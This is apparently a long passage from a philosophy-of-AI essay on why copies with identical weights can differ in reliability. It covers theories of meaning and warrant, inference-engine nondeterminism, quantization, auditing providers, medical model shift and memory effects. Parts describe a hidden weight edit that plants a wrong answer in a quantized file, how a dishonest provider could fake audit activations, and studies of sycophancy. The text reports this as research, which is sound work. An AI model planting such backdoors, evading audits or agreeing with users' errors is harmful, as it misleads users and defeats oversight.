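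Training by feedback fits Shea's account well, but it matters what the feedback rewards. Rewarding a network for predicting the next token selects for matching the text, even when the text is false. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training on people's preferences can give internal states the function of representing the world, because people prefer factually accurate answers.

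The disk's copy was never trained, and its weights don't change in use, so it can't learn as Swampman does. Its owner could still test it, keep it because its summaries were good, and be ready to delete it if they weren't. If this kind of selection is enough to create a function, the outputs would start to mean something at some point while the file was in use. The probability of each output would stay the same, so a hospital that checked the summaries against patients' records would find no change in their accuracy.

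### What the user was asking about

The obvious reply to the Alex Reed objection is that the person asking decides who the question is about. For example, a concert organiser who has booked a cellist called Alex Reed might ask both copies where he was born, for the programme. Both answer Leeds, so both are right if her cellist was born there and wrong if he was born in Hull, regardless of whose biography the developers used.

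Another organiser could type the same words about the other Alex Reed. The same copy's answer would then be right for one organiser and wrong for the other, so a tester needs to know whom each user means as well as what they typed. That information is about the operating conditions, not the copy's training history.

In the hospital, the notes usually determine whom a name refers to. "Mrs Khan" in a summary refers to the patient the notes describe, whatever the model's training texts contained about people called Khan.

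The case is less clear when the model supplies the name. The organiser, with nobody in mind yet, asks for a cellist born in Leeds, and both copies answer "Alex Reed". One way to mark the answer is to check, as she would, whether a cellist of that name was born in Leeds. Both copies' answers then pass, and so does the disk's. An externalist could instead insist that the name refers to whoever the training articles were about, which makes the second copy's answer false. This seems a poor way to measure reliability, because she could take the "false" answer, look up Alex Reed of Leeds, book him, and get what she asked for.

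The externalist has a better case if the user doesn't look Alex Reed up and instead asks, "Has Alex Reed recorded any Bach?" She knows the name only from the model, so on a theory like Kripke's, her question is about whoever the name refers to when the model uses it. The articles the model was trained on therefore help determine the right answer.

The two copies can also differ in reliability on questions about their own histories. Swampman would sincerely tell people where he went to school, and he would be wrong, though Davidson would have been right to say the same thing. Likewise, if someone asks each copy whether its developer trained it on medical texts and both answer yes, the answer may be true of one and false of the other. This exception holds under any theory of meaning, because the copies are answering questions about different objects and the relevant facts differ.

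We can limit how much such cases matter. Let $q$ be the probability that the correctness of an output depends on the copy's history. Both copies give each output with the same probability, so they can differ in reliability only through these cases:

$$|R_A - R_B| \le q$$

If one output in 50 is of this kind, the copies' reliabilities differ by at most two percentage points. For a summariser that works only from patients' notes, $q$ should be close to zero.

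Under Cappelen and Dever's own theory, users have some influence over what outputs mean. They choose between versions of externalism by asking which would give people interpreting the system the most knowledge. Suppose SmartCredit often misjudges people who speculate in bitcoin. Its warning could mean "high risk" on one version of the theory and "either a bitcoin speculator or high risk" on another. Which reading gives the bank more knowledge depends partly on how many speculators apply and whether the bank lends to them. If a bank's lending policy can help determine what "high risk" means, it would be odd to deny that an organiser's question can help determine who "Alex Reed" refers to.

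Cappelen and Dever doubt that the blinking light on a stop-sign detector can be treated as evidence of a stop sign in the way that smoke is evidence of fire. Some people would treat it this way to do without meaning altogether. But training shows only that some very complicated property of the photographs has matched the labels so far, and a few strips of coloured tape can be enough to stop that property from matching real stop signs. So Cappelen and Dever see no good reason to expect the detector to be reliable on new pictures.

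This is a serious worry about how we know that a detector is reliable, but it gives no reason to think that two identical detectors could differ in reliability, since the same tape would fool both. The worry also seems too pessimistic. If the maker tests the detector on new pictures, taken at random from the roads where it will be used, a good result is a reason to expect it to work there, whatever property it tracks.

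### Labelling an internal feature

Externalism holds that what an internal state is about depends partly on the system's environment. This causes more trouble for people who want to say what a model's internal states are about. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes that researchers try to build "thought logs", which would list a system's goals and judgements as it works. A log might record, for example, that the system aims to win a game of chess and gives an 80% probability to winning if it makes a certain move. Chalmers accepts that if externalism is true, nobody could write such a log from the computations alone.

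One of his examples is a feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The feature becomes active mainly when the input mentions or shows the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. A copy of this model assembled by chance would have the same feature, which would respond to the same inputs and have the same effect when amplified. An engineer could therefore use the label "Golden Gate Bridge" to predict or steer either model, although a strict externalist would say the label is true only of the trained model.

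Chalmers offers three ways to handle this problem. Researchers can include facts about the environment when they interpret a model, though it may be hard to say in advance which facts they need, and some may be unknown. They can use only "narrow" content, which depends only on the model's internal states. Or they can mix the two, using facts about the environment where they have them and descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He thinks such descriptions usually lose little explanatory power.

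A researcher could label a feature in the two models trained on different cellists "someone called Alex Reed, described as a cellist from Leeds", and the label would fit both copies. Labeling it "the Alex Reed who was born in Hull" would add information that nobody could find in the weights, and it would be wrong for one of the copies.

Narrow labels are less useful when a researcher wants to call an internal state mistaken. Chalmers mentions that other bridges can activate the Golden Gate feature too. This could be an error, or the feature could stand for a wider class of bridges. The weights determine how strongly each picture activates the feature, but not how strongly it should. Researchers have to take that standard from the training, the designers' intentions or the use they have in mind.

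Millière and Buckner describe a test for mistakes of this kind. When a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb, researchers use a probe to check whether its activations register the subject as plural and, if so, whether changing them to register a singular subject corrects the verb. The test would give the same result on the disk's copy. But the change corrects a misrepresentation only if the activations already have the function of registering number. On a teleological theory, only the trained copy's activations have that function.

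For similar reasons, Landau and Keren object to claims that large models are converging on a shared picture of reality. The evidence for these claims is that different models tend to treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren reply that similarity in internal structure doesn't determine what that structure represents. The two cellist models are an extreme case, since their internal structures match perfectly and externalists can still deny that they represent the same man.

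### Equal reliability and equal warrant

Even if two copies are right equally often, one might give its users knowledge while the other only makes lucky guesses. Philosophers call what separates knowledge from a lucky guess "warrant", and they disagree about whether it depends on history. Their theories are about beliefs, and whether a model has beliefs is disputed, but we can still ask what the theories would imply for its outputs.

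Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). On the simplest reading of the theory, the two copies' outputs are equally justified, because the same calculation produces them. But Goldman described his theory as historical. He held that the justification of a remembered belief depends partly on how the person first acquired it, so remembering a lucky guess for ten years doesn't make it a justified belief.

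This matters for facts that a model has stored in its weights. When the summariser reports that a patient's potassium is low, both copies get that information from the notes in the same way. The summariser may add that low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, which the notes don't mention. The trained copy has this information in its weights because it was trained on medical texts. The disk's copy has it by chance, and random bits hardly ever store truths. The two copies are equally justified if the process starts when the notes arrive, but not if it starts when the information entered the weights. This is the generality problem that Conee and Feldman raised, except that we have to choose a stretch of time as well as a type of process.

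Goldman gave history a larger role in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), where he held that a belief formed by a learned method is justified only if the person acquired the method in a suitable way. A student who learns one correct method from a teacher whose other methods are nearly all wrong would get right answers without being justified in believing them. The disk's copy is in a worse position than the student because it had no teacher.

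Alvin Plantinga argued against reliabilism by imagining a man whose brain lesion causes him to believe, among other things, that he has a brain lesion. The man has no evidence for this. A belief produced this way is bound to be true, but Plantinga denied that the man knows it. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) he argued that a belief has warrant only if properly working faculties produce it, in the kind of environment they suit, and according to a design plan successfully aimed at truth. The disk's copy has no design plan, so its outputs have no warrant on this theory. The trained copy has designers, but part of its training aimed at predicting text, true or not. Plantinga's conditions might therefore favour only the abilities that developers trained by rewarding correct answers.

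Ernest Sosa used Swampman to argue against this theory in the same year. Nobody designed Swampman, and no process of selection shaped him, but it seems he could still have warranted beliefs. If he sees a lorry coming and jumps out of the way, he seems to know about the lorry. By the same reasoning, if the disk's copy extracts a potassium level from the notes exactly as the trained copy does, its output seems to lack nothing.

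Sosa's objection assumes that Swampman has beliefs, which Davidson and Millikan denied. Someone who accepts teleosemantics can therefore keep Plantinga's theory, but must say that Swampman has no belief about the lorry. That seems a serious drawback, since such a belief naturally explains why he jumped. The objection is also less convincing for what Swampman seems to remember than for what he sees. He can describe Davidson's friends accurately, but he has never met them, so his accuracy looks like luck.

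Peter Graham tries to keep a role for history but requires less of it. He uses the term entitlement for a kind of warrant that doesn't require the believer to have reasons. In his view, a belief has it when the process that formed the belief is working normally and has the function of reliably forming true beliefs. Functions come from a process's history, and *Functions, Warrant, History* (2014) argues that trial-and-error learning can create them as well as evolution, so a newly formed Swampman lacks entitlement but might gain it fairly soon. Training that rewards correct answers resembles trial and error, so the trained copy plausibly qualifies. The disk's copy would qualify later, if at all, through something like its owner's decision to keep it for its accuracy.

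Conversely, Graham's theory also allows a process to keep its warrant while becoming less reliable. If a process works normally but is moved to misleading surroundings, its beliefs can still have entitlement even though most of them are false. This might be true of a trained summariser that a hospital moved to a ward with misleading templates. The disk's copy, running in a ward with good templates, would have less warrant even though it would be right far more often.

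Whether a doctor who relies on either copy is justified in her own beliefs is a separate question, which computational reliabilism, a theory of trust in computer results, tries to answer. If she only wants correct summaries, it is hard to see why the model's own warrant should concern her. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as a guide who knows the way. He suggests that knowledge is still worth more because it lasts, whereas true opinions tend to be lost. The trained copy lacks even this advantage, because the disk's copy has the same weights and will keep giving the same answers for just as long.

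## Identical weights run on different software and hardware

The trained copy of a model and the copy saved on disk give the same answers only if both run on the same software and hardware. Two hospitals with the same file may use different chips and software, and even one machine may answer the same input differently on different runs. This variation matters for trust if it makes errors more frequent, and much less if it changes which answers are wrong but not how many.

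### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits, so they round after nearly every step. As a result, the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

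On the left, $10^{20}$ is so large that the 0.1 is lost in rounding. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. A large model adds up long lists of products at every layer. Chips split these sums into parts to save time, and different chips and programs split them differently.

The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't matter, because the most probable token is far enough ahead. Suppose, though, that the hospital's model has written "Potassium is" and scores "low" at 12.501 and "slightly" at 12.500 as the next token. A rounding difference of 0.002 can reverse their order, so that one machine writes "low" and another writes "slightly", even if both use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Each machine then feeds its own text back into the model, so the inputs differ, and the rest of the summaries can differ by much more than rounding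 alone could explain.

Outputs can also vary on the same machine. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that programs on GPUs, the chips that run most models, split their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines as saying that nearly all hosted models give inconsistent answers primarily because the load on servers varies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy runs across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that the variation almost disappeared when 32-bit numbers, which store more digits, replaced 16-bit ones.

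In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) ran the same model, prompts and engine on a single GPU and changed only the kernel, the small program that multiplies the model's matrices. Each kernel reproduced its own text exactly after a restart, but the two kernels' texts differed on all 64 prompts in the largest comparison. The same weights had therefore produced two different, repeatable mappings from inputs to outputs. The kernels' choices diverged mostly where the two leading candidate tokens were nearly tied. Chen traced the difference to how the kernels rescale and round their results. When Chen altered the scaling numbers so that rescaling needed no rounding, the texts matched.

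### Benchmark scores on different engines

An inference engine is a program that loads a model's weights and generates text with them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 engines and tested how much the choice of engine affects benchmark scores. They ran five open models, with 4 to 30 billion weights, on five popular engines and on Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference. The four benchmarks covered school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), short factual questions and programming. Pape and colleagues used the same prompts, greedy decoding and one type of GPU throughout, and processed one request at a time.

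The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that two of the models solved.

| Software | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47 | 90.83 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 90.47 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 90.45 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 90.45 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 90.45 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 90.75 |

The DeepSeek reasoning model scored 16.6 percentage points lower on Ollama. Qwen3 4B's scores varied by only 0.38 points on the same problems, but by 4.08 points on GPQA.

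Most of the DeepSeek gap came from default settings that a user can correct. Ollama put an extra start-of-text marker in front of each prompt, and removing it raised the DeepSeek score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once the model has used them. The penalty is a poor fit for worked mathematics, where the same numbers recur, and switching it off raised the score by 11.67 points. Pape and colleagues report the two corrections separately, but if the gains added up, they would more than close the gap.

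Two of the engines, llama.cpp and Ollama, needed a converted weight file, so their results aren't strictly a comparison of identical files. The conversion probably doesn't explain Ollama's low score, since llama.cpp used the same file format and nearly matched the reference. The other three engines used the original format. LMDeploy added a start-of-text marker, and without it scored 78.24 on GSM8K. With that correction, all the programs that used the original format scored within a quarter of a point of each other.

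Other differences come from the arithmetic, and users can't easily remove them. One source is prefix caching, in which an engine saves its calculations for some text and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. On GPQA, turning caching off raised the DeepSeek score by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 on llama.cpp. Pape and colleagues found no numerical shortcut that consistently helped or hurt. GPQA has 198 questions, so 3.54 points is a net change of seven answers. That is enough to reorder two closely matched models on a leaderboard, but it's weak evidence that the model would be less reliable with caching on over many more questions.

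In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested caching on more questions, using three models and five sets of 200 GSM8K problems. Turning caching on changed the text of 34% to 47% of the answers. The average changes in accuracy were −0.10, +0.90 and 0.00 points, small compared with the variation between sets. For Qwen3-8B, about 1.5% of answers went from right to wrong and about 1.4% from wrong to right. A hospital with similar results would see about as many errors with caching as without it, but the errors would be in different patients' summaries.

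Ordinary settings can matter far more. In another of Verma's tests, Qwen3-8B solved 93.18% of GSM8K problems when the software let it write up to 1,024 tokens, and 0.08% when the limit was eight.

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of the inference engine depends heavily on the model. They ran three small models on six tests of factual knowledge and social bias, and put all scores on a 0-to-1 scale. With greedy decoding and identical weights, vLLM's scores differed from the reference by an average of 0.001 for a Llama model and 0.000 for a Gemma model. For a Qwen model, the average difference was 0.025, and the differences were statistically significant on 10 of 11 measures. Ollama used a separately converted model file, so its results can't isolate the effect of the software.

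Masoudian and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to the arithmetic in vLLM's kernels, but a repetition penalty might be a simpler explanation. By default, their reference software applied this penalty to Qwen but not to the other two models, while vLLM applied it to none of them. The settings they list for the greedy runs don't include the penalty, so the defaults may have stayed in force.

The inference engine can affect safety as well as accuracy. Pape and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model prompts designed to make it produce harmful text, and their success rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Readers of published results often can't account for such effects because they aren't told which engine was used. Among 2,257 papers whose authors ran open models and released no code, only 36% named the engine.

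### A compiler fault at Anthropic

Faults in the software or hardware that runs a model can also change its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes one that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

Anthropic runs its Claude models on several kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs. On TPUs, the models computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to save time. Steps that should have produced the same most probable token sometimes produced different ones, and the most probable token dropped out of the options for the model's output. Anthropic's engineers noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

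In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to two other models. It has since switched to an exact method.

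The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations missed it, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. The company gives no figure for how many more answers were wrong. Nobody could have found the fault by inspecting the weights, because it arose after the model's part of the calculation.

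### Quantized copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Rio's 397 billion weights would take up about 740 gibibytes at 16 bits each, while the 308-gibibyte copy uses fewer than seven bits per weight on average. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe a common method. Software divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale for each block and a short whole number for each weight. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.12, −0.31 and 0.26 become 1, −3 and 3, and the model calculates with 0.1, −0.3 and 0.3.

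A quantized copy has different weights from the original, even if it has the same name. Masoudian and colleagues cite earlier work that found accuracy losses of 2 to 8 points with 4-bit and 8-bit weights. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) reports that some quantized files in public registries don't work at all.

Developers can sign a weights file cryptographically, which lets users check who released it and that nobody has altered it since. But they sign the full-precision file, and usually somebody else makes the quantized copies that people run. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized files in GGUF, a popular format. None of the publishers had recorded everything a third party would need to recreate a file exactly from its source. Every collection lacked a full record of the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings.

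These details affect the weights. When Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on two types of processor, they got different files for three of the four formats they tried. The cause was again rounding, and one compiler setting made the files identical. Someone who works out the missing details can reproduce many of the published files. Liu and Tsai did this for four of the collections and recreated seven of eight files exactly.

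Unintended differences between files for the same model seem harmless. In one test, they changed a standard measure of how well a model predicts text by 0.06%, which could easily have been chance. But someone could hide a deliberate change among them. Liu and Tsai made very small edits to the weights for a single token, which their statistical checks didn't flag, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

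If the maker of the quantized copy signed it, users would know who made it but not whether it was faithful to the original. They could confirm that it was by quantizing the original weights themselves and getting an identical file. But this wouldn't protect them from a developer who had designed the original weights to misbehave once quantized.

### Checking what a provider runs

A hospital that uses a model through a supplier's website sees only the text it produces and has no weights file to compare with the published one. The supplier could save money by running a quantized copy or a smaller model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the published weights. Researchers have since developed several ways to check that a supplier is running the model it promised, but none checks whether the answers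 are correct.

The obvious check is to run the same prompt on a trusted copy, but honest outputs differ too. Karvonen and colleagues reduce this problem by having the provider and the checker use the same random numbers. To choose a token, the software adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. The checker can therefore work out which token $v$ its own copy would have picked, and measure how far the provider's token $c$ falls short:

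$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's score, $g$ is its random number, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the random numbers affect which token is picked. $\delta$ is zero when both sides pick the same token, which happened for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. By averaging $\delta$ over 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could tell a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly.

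The method is less sensitive when the two sides use different hardware. For one model, honest variation between GPUs hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. One honest implementation differed from the reference about as much as a version with deliberately reduced precision did. Karvonen and colleagues let users decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

If the provider also sends compressed activations, two tokens are enough to detect a 4-bit copy. But this check confirms only that the stated weights produce those activations when they process the text. A dishonest provider could write any text and then run the stated model over it to produce the activations.

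Cryptographic proofs give a stronger guarantee but are very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens of output from a 13-billion-weight model would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. Under the scheme in *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider proves the weaker claim that its calculation stayed within an allowed distance of the full-precision model's, and does so only for the queries an auditor selects.

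Other tests use only the text a service returns, so they don't need the provider's help, but they can wrongly flag honest providers. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that a provider's hidden system prompt can make such a test falsely indicate that the provider has swapped the model. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that changes to a model's settings can have the same effect. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore sets its threshold using the stated model's responses under many legitimate configurations. An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 US cents in service charges.

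### Does the execution stack count as internal?

Someone could object that the execution stack may be part of a model's internal structure, since weights do nothing until software runs them. If so, two copies of the weights on different engines differ internally, and their different scores don't count against the claim that internal structure determines a model's outputs.

It is reasonable to count the software and hardware that run a model as part of its internal structure. Ollama's repetition penalty, for example, is as much a part of turning a question into an answer as any layer of the network. But this definition gives an inspector far more to examine. Verma's list of what someone would have to record to replay an output exactly includes the tokeniser, the versions of the engine, driver and kernels, the number and arrangement of the GPUs, the number formats, and the state of the random-number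 generator. It also includes the contents of the cache, the order of earlier requests and the other requests in the batch. Even with all of this, Verma doesn't guarantee an exact replay.

The other requests in the batch are whatever other customers sent at that moment, so it would be odd to call them part of the model's internal structure. Engineers can remove their influence. Karvonen and colleagues note that kernels designed to ignore batch size give identical results as long as the model, software and device stay the same. These kernels are slower, but they would let an inspector examine the stack once and repeat the examination only when the provider changes part of it.

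The inspector would also need other methods, because neither probes and circuits nor a proof about the weights would have revealed Anthropic's compiler fault. Probes and circuits describe what happens to the activations, and a proof may assume exact arithmetic that no real chip performs. The fault could depend on whether debugging tools were on, so an inspector who attached one might have seen the system working properly.

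The hospital needs less than this, because its summaries can vary in wording as long as errors are rare. It could choose one file, engine and group of settings, run its 500 test cases on exactly that combination, and rerun them whenever any part changes.

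## Identical weights used in different surroundings

A model's error rate can change even after a hospital has fixed the weights file, inference engine and settings. The hospital may admit different patients, its software may start to give the model different text, and medical facts may change. In the formula for reliability, these changes affect how often each input occurs and which outputs are correct, but not the model's mapping from inputs to outputs.

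### One heart model in four countries

In *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model that checks electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of a weak heart. Its neural network scores each ECG from 0 to 1, and the software reports a positive result for scores above about 0.56. A positive result means the heart's main chamber probably pumps out no more than 40% of its blood with each beat. The developers had trained the network on about 94,000 patients of the Mayo Clinic in the US, whose average age was 61.5.

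Adedinsewo and colleagues ran the network on ECGs from pregnant women and new mothers (median age 31) at 11 hospitals, using the same threshold for all of them. They then compared the results with ultrasound scans of the women's hearts. The table groups the six Nigerian hospitals together, and its last column is calculated from the study's counts.

| Site | Weak hearts found | Other women correctly cleared | All results correct |
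|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 13 of 17 (76.5%) | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Israel | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Pakistan | 4 of 18 (22.2%) | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| North Dakota, US | 1 of 2 (50.0%) | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Georgia, US | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 90.3% | 83.2% |
| Florida, US | 23 of 48 (47.9%) | 92.8% | 77.9% |

The last column gives the model's reliability at each site. It is much higher in Pakistan than in Florida, even though the model missed 14 of the 18 weak hearts in Pakistan. The model scored well there because few women had the condition, and a program that cleared everybody would have been right 92.1% of the time. The first column of figures is more useful to a hospital that wants to catch weak hearts.

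Those figures come from small numbers of women, and North Dakota's comes from only two. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Nigeria and Pakistan, though, because their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (50.1% to 93.2% and 6.4% to 47.6%).

The same product had looked much steadier in an earlier test. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, ran it on 13,960 adults at four US health systems, with an average age of 66. It found 84.5% of the weak hearts and cleared 83.6% of the other patients, and both figures were above 80% at every system. However, it missed more weak hearts among patients under 40, a warning sign that it might not work equally well everywhere. The developer has since updated the software around the network, so comparing the two studies is less exact than comparing the sites in the table.

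Among the mothers, the model found only 46.1% of weak hearts overall but cleared 96.8% of the other women. This pattern looks more like a general drop in scores, which would leave many weak hearts just under the threshold. If the model had simply become worse at telling the two groups apart, we would expect both figures to fall. AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, can help check this. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains it as the probability that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, so a coin flip scores 0.5. The ECG model scored 0.92 in the earlier study and 0.865 among the mothers, a much smaller decline than in the share of weak hearts it found. A clinic could therefore find more weak hearts by lowering the threshold, without changing any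 weights, but it would also get more false alarms.

Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor result in Pakistan. The hospital there used a brand of ECG machine that was rare in the training data, and the measurements in its digital files didn't match its printed reports, so the researchers had to recalibrate them. Both problems affect the model's input. The hospital's staff also estimated by eye how much blood each heart pumped, sometimes using handheld scanners. The model's outputs were checked against these estimates, so some of the 14 "missed" hearts may not have been weak.

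The researchers also tested a newer version of the network, which has the same architecture but different weights because the developer retrained it on far more patients. It found all 17 weak hearts in Nigeria but still only four of the 18 in Pakistan.

Distribution shift, a change in the mix of inputs a model receives, is common in medicine. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three collections of intensive-care records, two at a time. Depending on the pair, between 18 and 29 of the 48 measurements examined differed significantly. These counts don't show how many errors the differences would cause, because a statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter.

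The share of a model's alarms that are correct sometimes varies more between settings than its ability to detect a condition. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* covers one X-ray product at four centres, all using the factory thresholds. When the product flagged consolidation or a similar shadow on the lung, it was right 7% of the time at one centre and 72% at another. Part of this difference arises because false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms where a condition is rare, and the proportion of patients with the finding ranged from under 5% at one centre to nearly 28% at another. The researchers describe the differences between centres as exploratory because some centres had very few cases of some conditions.

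A well-known failure of this kind is a model that the health-records company Epic released in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. When outside researchers tested the model at nine hospitals, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.72.

Epic's replacement lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. All four systems had adjusted their copies, so their weights were no longer identical. The remaining variation in AUROC could come from the weights, the patients or both. Wong and colleagues suggest it comes from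 the patients, because the model did worse at the two specialist centres, where more of the sepsis began after admission and was probably harder to predict.

### Events after the training data end

Facts can change after training, as the name of Kazakhstan's capital did, and make a model's old answers wrong. Users also ask about events that happened after the developer collected the training data. In that case, the old answers may all still be correct, but the weights hold no information about the new events.

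*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measured the effect of such questions by asking language models for the probabilities of events before and after their training cutoff, the date when their training data end. It graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For example, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

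GPT-5.1's error rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. If the news had become harder to predict, both models should have got worse at the same time. Human forecasters scored nearly the same on the earlier questions (0.232) as on the later ones (0.243), while the models' average rose from 0.11 to 0.24.

For the earlier questions, the researchers told the models to pretend they didn't know what happened next. The low error suggests that this failed and that the models were partly recalling outcomes. On the later questions, where they had nothing to recall, they did about as well as the humans and hardly better than answering 50% every time. The models' forecasting skill was therefore probably modest all along, and their error jumped because they could no longer recall the answers.

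A hospital that wants to know which facts its model may lack can't fully rely on the developer's stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real cutoff may be a few months later than the stated one, and that a system prompt can reveal later facts. One way to check is to look for the date at which a model's answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (2025) does this with 1,713 questions about news from the previous five years, chosen because nobody could have answered them accurately before the events were reported.

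Researchers who add news articles to the input also have to keep out later facts. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) dated each article by when a web crawler collected it, because some of the articles' own publication dates were as late as 2029.

### Conversations, memories and retrieved text

Many assistants store facts about their users and add them to later prompts. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when such memories do harm, describes the simplest arrangement as

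$$p = [M_u \,\|\, q], \qquad y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$$

Here $M_u$ is the list of stored statements about user $u$, $q$ is the new question, and $\|$ means that the software joins the two texts into one prompt $p$. The model $f$, with weights $\theta$, then produces the answer $y$. A new memory changes $p$ and can therefore change $y$, but it does not change $\theta$. If the software deletes the memory, the model will answer the question as it would have before the memory was added, apart from the usual randomness. Long conversations and retrieved documents also lengthen the prompt without changing $\theta$.

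The effect on accuracy can be large. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested three models on factual questions preceded by a user's mistaken memory, such as a remark from an old conversation that Sydney is the capital of Australia. All three became less accurate, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell the most, from 56.1% to 40.2%. The models tended to adopt the user's mistake, a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

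Even accurate memories can mislead a model. *Memadapter* (2026) reports that, on test questions selected because their accompanying memories were both accurate and relevant, adding the memories cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. In medicine, for example, if the software has correctly stored that a patient dislikes taking tablets, the model might play down a tablet that she needs. However, the questions came from benchmarks designed to expose harmful effects of memory, so the drop in everyday use may be much smaller.

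In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems with five families of models, using conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions. Sycophancy was up to 40% more frequent with a memory system than when the models received the original conversation. The researchers attribute much of this increase to the programs that decide what to store, which tended to save short extracts from what the user had said and lose the context that corrected it. A doctor using such a system could get a worse answer than a colleague whose software kept the whole conversation, even if both used the same model.

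A conversation can also cause errors without any stored memory. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, with either complete instructions at the start or the details spread over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the details arrived gradually. The models often guessed at missing details, attempted a full solution too early, and then stuck to it.

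*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on mathematics problems. When the researchers removed the model's earlier replies from the prompt but kept the user's messages, performance partly recovered. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the underlying problem is a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, and report that a method for reducing the mismatch restores much of the lost performance. The two explanations suggest different repairs, but in both, the same weights do better or worse depending on the text they receive.

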